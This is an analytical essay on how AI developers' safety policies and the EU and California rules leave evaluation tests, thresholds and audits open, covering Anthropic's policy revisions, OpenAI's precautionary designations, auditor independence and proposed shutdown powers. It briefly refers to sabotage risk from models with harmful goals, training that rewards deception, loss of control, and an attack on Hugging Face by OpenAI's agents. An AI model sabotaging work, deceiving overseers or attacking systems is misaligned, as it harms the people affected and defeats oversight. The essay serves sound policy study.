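But version 2.0 was stricter in another way, because it shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic. Suppose a model scores 40% on the autonomy tasks in an evaluation that left out some useful tools. Under version 1.0, the model hasn't reached the pass mark, so training can continue. Under version 2.0, Anthropic has to show that the model would still be far from the threshold with better tools, or else treat it as though it had crossed. The weakness is that Anthropic also decides whether its evidence is sufficient.

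An outside auditor could have made that decision instead. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee doubted that any third party could yet carry out such an audit. A METR employee replied that METR's capacity was limited, but that AI companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger constraint.

### Assessments "more subjective than we would like"

The change mattered more as models got closer to the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept a relatively simple way to rule out dangerous research ability. If a model couldn't reliably do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, Anthropic didn't need to test whether it could replace a researcher.

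By early 2026, this shortcut was probably no longer very useful. METR had estimated a 50% time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic then had to judge directly whether a model could do everything an entry-level researcher does, including the parts that are hard to turn into a test.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 2.2 specified what staff should do if they could not rule out a threshold, but not how difficult or subjective an assessment could become before it counted as a failure to rule one out.

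Anthropic therefore stopped relying solely on these assessments. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 with the announcement. A model that crossed the research threshold would have required ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model with harmful goals. The sabotage report seems to cover much of what that case would have covered.

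This is a sensible response to an unclear threshold, because Anthropic did part of the required work without first settling whether the model had crossed it. But staff still had to judge whether the risk of sabotage was acceptable, and a report has no pass mark to settle that either.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Two weeks later, Anthropic released version 3.0, a complete rewrite. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it.

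Its main example was biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show the risk was high, because making a weapon also takes practical laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

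When test results were ambiguous, Anthropic introduced the safeguards anyway, and it activated ASL-3 protections for the relevant models in May 2025. But saying "we aren't sure" did little to persuade governments and other companies to follow. The ambiguity of the tests was only part of the reason for the rewrite. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements.

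The consequences of crossing a threshold changed as well. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promised to follow those recommendations alone. It committed to delaying a highly capable model only in some situations, such as when it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

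Anthropic now says developers should make a "strong argument" that their models won't cause a catastrophe. It admitted that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", which is the comparability problem with open standards. It thought that independent third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on its own Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

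Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the report leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own staff and governing bodies decide whether both conditions apply. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

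### Three attempts to define a doubling

Version 3.0 set the research threshold at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers weren't sure what this meant, because AI might double researchers' productivity without doubling progress, for instance if their experiments had to wait for computing power.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this wording with two alternative conditions. A model crosses the threshold if it could fully replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold also applies if AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and automated research is a plausible cause.

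In a footnote's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) revised the definition again. Progress now also has to be twice as fast as the fastest rate that developers sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research. These invented figures, in points a year on some index of capabilities, show the difference:

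| Rate of progress | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | 15 |
| Expected rate now without AI's help | 8 |
| Actual rate | 16 |

The actual rate is twice the expected rate, so it would count as a doubling in version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires the actual rate to reach 30, so it doesn't count there, even though half of all progress comes from AI. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same pace.

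That reason is coherent, and the revision helps outsiders because they can at least estimate past rates of progress, while nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved without AI's help. If progress is clearly slower than twice the best past rate, and nobody expects it to speed up, there hasn't been a doubling, whatever the unobservable rate is. The revision also makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic still names no index for measuring progress and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

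### A weapons threshold that moved in two directions

Version 3.3, in May 2026, changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model reached it if it could significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The model must now be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such work requires. Anthropic kept this wording in version 3.4.

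According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, but not have any of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists. The weapon only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

| Hypothetical model | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Greatly speeds up experts' work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but can't replace a leading specialist | Reached | Not reached |
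| Replaces that specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not reached | Reached |

Neither wording is stricter in every case. A regulator who knew only that a model was below the threshold in both April and June couldn't assume it had passed the same test twice.

The new wording does guard against one kind of drift, because Anthropic compares a team that has the new model with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. If it compared each model with the one before, ten small improvements could each look harmless but add up to a large one.

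These later versions describe the dangerous capabilities in more detail but do not go back to naming tests for them. Anthropic hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time. The latest version of the policy appears to be 3.4.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has since rated the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. It is tempting to conclude that the newer model is more dangerous. It may be, but a higher rating could have several causes:

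- Opus 5.5 may be more capable of doing harm, or more inclined to.
- Anthropic may have weakened or lost confidence in some of its safeguards. Its Risk Reports assess the risk that remains after safeguards, so the rating can rise even if the model is no worse.
- The assessors may have started to require stronger evidence before calling a risk "very low".
- Different people may have made the assessment.

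A policy change is a less likely explanation, because both models came out after version 3.4 took effect in July. But Anthropic doesn't define "very low" or "low" in that version, or attach a response to either label, so the assessors could have changed what they meant by the words without anybody amending the policy.

The two labels alone aren't enough to separate these causes. Anthropic could learn more by having the people who assessed Opus 5.5 reassess the original evidence on Opus 5, much as graders can rescore old answers.

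They should then reassess it with everything learned since. If Opus 5 moves to "low" only at this point, Anthropic has learned something new about the older model.

Commercial pressure is unlikely to explain this change, because a company trying to reassure customers would be more likely to lower the rating. But that doesn't make the two ratings comparable.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, and noted that it used its own models to make the ratings.

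The choice of grader matters here because deciding who is "leading" a piece of work takes judgement. If Claude proposes an experiment, a researcher changes half of the design, and Claude then runs it, one grader might credit Claude and another the researcher. An AI grader might also favour work that resembles its own, although the direction and size of any such bias would need testing.

If Anthropic used a newer version of Claude to grade the August records, that change could explain part of the rise. Anthropic could check by having the newer version rate the February records too. To find out whether Claude's ratings are too generous in general, Anthropic would need people to rate a sample of the records without seeing Claude's ratings.

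The mix of work could also have changed. If Claude leads 50% of coding projects and no others, the share of all projects it leads rises from 10% to 25% when coding grows from 20% to 50% of projects, without Claude improving at anything.

The index doesn't show how close Anthropic is to its research threshold. A model that leads 26% of the work isn't 26% of the way to replacing the research staff, because the remaining work may be much harder. Claude could also lead most projects while overall progress stays about the same. The rise in the index is still a good reason for Anthropic to examine the threshold more closely.

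### OpenAI's precautionary designations

OpenAI has faced the same difficulty with its own capability levels, "High" and the more serious "Critical". In the February 2026 system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, and that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

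Like Anthropic under version 2.2, OpenAI responds to an uncertain result with more protection, which is usually the safer way to err. With its sabotage reports, Anthropic took some of the same precautions but maintained that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.

However, a precautionary rule depends on good elicitation, because evaluators who don't give a model the right tools may sincerely believe they have ruled out an ability it has. Both companies need a standard for how thoroughly to test a model before ruling out an ability.

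Precautionary labels are also poor measures of progress. OpenAI went from its first High designation in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about seven months, but GPT-5.3-Codex may have been well below the High threshold or just above it. The dates therefore show when OpenAI decided to treat its models as more dangerous, but they don't measure how much more capable the models had become.

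## What laws and official rules name, and who fills in the rest

A company can rewrite its own safety policy in weeks, but amending a law takes much longer. Legislators have therefore mostly written open duties to evaluate AI models and left companies, auditors or officials to work out what the duties mean. In the European Union and California, the rules are more precise about deadlines, paperwork and who has to comply than about the tests.

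### The EU's duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't list the protocols. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail.

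Developers don't have to sign the Code, and can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. Its AI Office assesses whether developers comply, and signing the Code isn't conclusive evidence that they do.

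In terms of the six parts of an evaluation, the Code divides the work roughly like this:

| Part | What the Code names | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Any further risks, and the detailed scenarios |
| Task set | Some open-ended testing | Which tests to run |
| Elicitation | At least as good as that of the relevant attackers | Prompts, tools and budget |
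| Grading | A description of how the developer scored the results | Grader and rubric |
| Threshold | Measurable risk levels, with a safety margin | Where the levels lie |
| Decision | No release while the risk is unacceptable | Which safeguards to add |

The third appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity (accurate results within the test setting), external validity (relevance to real use) and reproducibility. The glossary suggests ways to show each quality, such as large samples, repeated runs and figures for how often graders agree. These are only examples, so a developer that ran every task once could argue that its large sample made up for the lack of repeated runs.

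The rule on elicitation is stricter. Developers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and must also test it with tools like those its users will have. A single plain prompt is not enough if attackers would try hundreds. But the Code doesn't specify how skilled or well funded these attackers are.

It does define them for developers' duty to protect their models from theft, where Samwald and colleagues describe outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. With a similar description for elicitation, the AI Office could ask whether a developer's test team had comparable people, time and money. Computer security is an older field, so it makes sense that its requirements are more exact. The difference fits Schuett and colleagues' advice to keep evaluation duties fairly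 abstract for now. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote that paper, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code.

The drafters dropped numerical performance indicators in the third draft. The numbers in the final text mostly concern resources and records. For example, the text calls 20 business days an appropriate time for most evaluations, and developers must send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

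The AI Office won't learn much from five samples. If a grader marked 5% of the answers wrongly, there is a 77% chance that none of the five contains an error (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). With 100 samples, the chance falls to about 0.6%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so what it learns will depend partly on how often it asks.

Thresholds are the most open part. Suppose two developers use the same test, but one sets its cyberattack threshold at 30% and the other at 60%. A model that scores 45% would need extra safeguards at the first developer but not at the second. Both developers have to justify their thresholds, and the AI Office could reject the second developer's reasons, but until it does, each developer's threshold applies.

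### How "state of the art" moves

Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at any given time. The "state of the art" goes beyond best practice to the forefront of research, governance and technology. Both can change without anyone amending the Code.

The first definition gives the industry considerable influence. If every developer adopts the same weak test, that test could become best practice. The second definition should prevent that test alone from setting the standard, because an academic group or a public institute can advance the state of the art even if no company follows. But companies often keep their best elicitation methods private, and a regulator can't easily hold one company to a method that only another company knows.

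Suppose a developer tests Model A in 2026 with the best elicitation methods then available, and A solves 40% of a set of cyberattack tasks. A year later, it tests Model B on the same tasks with better methods, and B solves 58%. Both evaluations comply with the Code. If the developer retests A with the 2027 methods and A solves 52%, 12 of the 18 points between the two original scores come from better elicitation and 6 from the new model.

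If the legal threshold is 50%, A was below it in 2026 and is above it in 2027, although neither the model nor the law has changed. This may be fair, because attackers may also have learned the new methods, which would make A more dangerous than it was. The Code requires developers to state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine their case that a model is safe enough, and to repeat the full risk assessment if those conditions arise. Better elicitation seems an obvious condition to include.

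Developers also have to report how scores compare across model versions and evaluation settings. The AI Office could interpret this as a duty to rerun an older model whenever the methods change, which would provide a common reference for comparing scores over time. It could also publish a dated list of the methods it considers state of the art. Without one or the other, readers of two reports written a year apart can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models.

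### Where the Code relies on benchmark scores

The Code comes closest to a specified standard in one of its exemptions. A developer can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, beyond a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenarios and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

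This comparison is clear and needs less judgement than deciding whether a risk is acceptable. But the Code doesn't name the benchmarks. If both models score 98% on a saturated test, the new one could be much more capable without scoring higher. The benchmarks have to be state of the art, which arguably rules out saturated ones, but the developer is the first to judge whether a benchmark qualifies.

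A series of small increases could also add up. The Code limits this by generally requiring a reference model to have gone through the full assessment, so a developer can't normally use one exempt model to exempt the next. However, models on the market before the Code came out can serve as references without a full assessment.

### California leaves the framework to the developer

California's main law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must publish a framework that describes how they use national and international standards, assess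 risk thresholds and reduce risks. They can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The developer therefore writes most of the standard it has to meet. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that companies have much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The report lists the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California has to make early on. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

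The law also penalises materially false statements about compliance, but falsity is harder to prove if the framework promises only "appropriate" testing. So a cautious lawyer may advise the company to be vague unless the state asks for detail.

In September 2026, California added two laws about AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that under Assembly Bill 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, and their reports must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations. Senate Bill 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show that they can assess AI risks and identify suitable metrics and methods.

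These laws specify who may audit and what a report must contain, but leave the choice of tests largely to the auditor. They don't require developers to get an audit. A developer that gets one may benefit if someone sues it over harm from its model, because the audit is relevant to the case, though not conclusive.

The state must also let verifiers reuse suitable earlier audits, including ones based on the management standard ISO 42001. This saves money, but an ISO 42001 audit mainly covers how a company manages its AI work, not what its models can do. Mondaq notes that verifiers will have to check for gaps. If they are lenient, one developer's verification could be based on extensive testing and another's mostly on documents.

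### Who should write the standard for an audit

A California Assembly committee analysed a bill under which a state commission would have published the standards and procedures that auditors use. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to consider instead having verifiers check developers' safety filings under "standards deemed adequate by an independent verification organization". That would have let the verifiers judge the standards as well as apply them.

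The November report that followed, by California's Government Operations Agency, moved the decision back towards the state by recommending that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verifiers would turn these standards into testing procedures, assess models throughout their development, and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

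The recommendations set out who would decide what counts as an adequate audit, but not yet much about what the audit must include. The governor's summary specifies no test or pass mark. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's standards would refer to national and international ones. Existing guidance of that kind leaves a lot to the evaluator, so two verifiers could turn the same baseline into quite different tests. The recommendations aren't binding, and the legislature was not due to return until 7 December.

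The report also proposes letting state officials order a developer to shut down a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. An open threshold is easier to defend here because nobody can list every emergency in advance, and officials don't need to compare models to decide that one has to stop.

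A proposed limit on AI systems that develop their own successors could be more specific. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes it as a cap on the computing power developers use to automate AI development, an amount they would have to disclose. Computing power is much easier to count than "autonomy", but a developer with more efficient methods could make more progress under the same cap.

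The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force, so the companies and the auditors they choose will probably settle most of the details.

| US rule or proposal | What it names | What it leaves open | Who fills in the rest |
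|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Which developers must publish a framework; reporting deadlines | Tests and thresholds | Developers |
| California's auditor laws | Independence rules; contents of an audit report | How to test a model | Auditors |
| California's November proposals | State standards, licensed verifiers, a shutdown power | Content of the standards; what evidence is compelling | State officials, then verifiers, with review by courts |
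| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | What the auditor tests | Probably companies and their auditors |

### The auditor's independence

An auditor who interprets an open standard has a lot of influence over the result, and developers usually choose and pay the auditors. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registration law, says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

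METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Few non-profits could easily pay that much, so they may depend on the company they are investigating, though this doesn't show that METR was lenient.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the situation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. The November report recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, which would stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor.

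OpenAI and the evaluators have each published their own terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document that OpenAI released in September. OpenAI wants outside assessors to examine its safety cases and test its safeguards. It wants them to check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. Each safety claim should be specific enough to test against evidence and state its conditions and limits.

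This is a sensible way to make an open standard easier to check without naming the tests. Its weakness is that OpenAI writes the claims, so an assessor could confirm a narrow claim and still miss a problem it doesn't cover. OpenAI says assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions and find risks it has overlooked, but they would need enough time and access to do so.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access that their own safety staff have.

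The two sets of terms overlap, since both call for more than one outside group and neither depends on a fixed list of tests. They differ in two ways that affect how far outsiders can trust the results:

- OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish, and the right to request redactions. That is compatible with editorial control only if assessors can refuse the redactions and OpenAI can't delay publication indefinitely. For outside testing after release, the EU Code sets a limit of 30 business days in most cases.
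- OpenAI expects assessors to take different parts of the work according to their expertise. This uses scarce specialists efficiently, but if only one group examines each question, nobody will find out whether a second group would have reached a different answer. Several groups with equal access could test the same question independently.

### How to tell whether open duties are converging

Supporters of open standards expect oversight to make companies' practices more alike over time. If evaluators working separately began to get similar results for the same model, that would be more convincing evidence of this than similar paperwork, because two companies can both report "state-of-the-art elicitation" and mean very different things.

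Suppose a regulator has three teams test the same model each year under an open standard. In the first year, they report that it solves 30%, 45% and 60% of the tasks they chose for a particular risk. Two years later, they report 43%, 45% and 47% for a newer model. If chance is unlikely to explain the narrower spread, and the teams didn't see one another's results, their interpretations of the standard have probably moved closer together. The regulator should still have them exchange tasks, because their scores could agree by accident even if their tests measure different things.

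Agreement could also mean that every team did only the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. To check, the regulator could give a fourth team several times the budget. If that team gets the model to solve 70% of the same tasks, the figure the other three agreed on is much too low.

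Assigning auditors would also produce useful evidence. Suppose one auditor approves 18 of the 20 safety cases it reviews, and another approves 12 of 20. If developers chose their auditors, the first auditor may be more lenient or may have had safer clients. If officials assigned the cases at random, safer clients would be a much less likely explanation. The gap is 30 percentage points, and chance alone would typically produce about 13, so officials would have good reason to investigate. They could have each auditor review some of the other's cases.

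In Europe, the AI Office is best placed to look for convergence, because signatories send it their full frameworks and detailed reports on their models, while the public may see only summaries. It could track how many attempts per task each company allows, how much it spends on elicitation and where it sets its thresholds. If these still differ widely for similar models and risks, and the AI Office never asks anyone to test again, companies are still deciding for themselves what the law requires.
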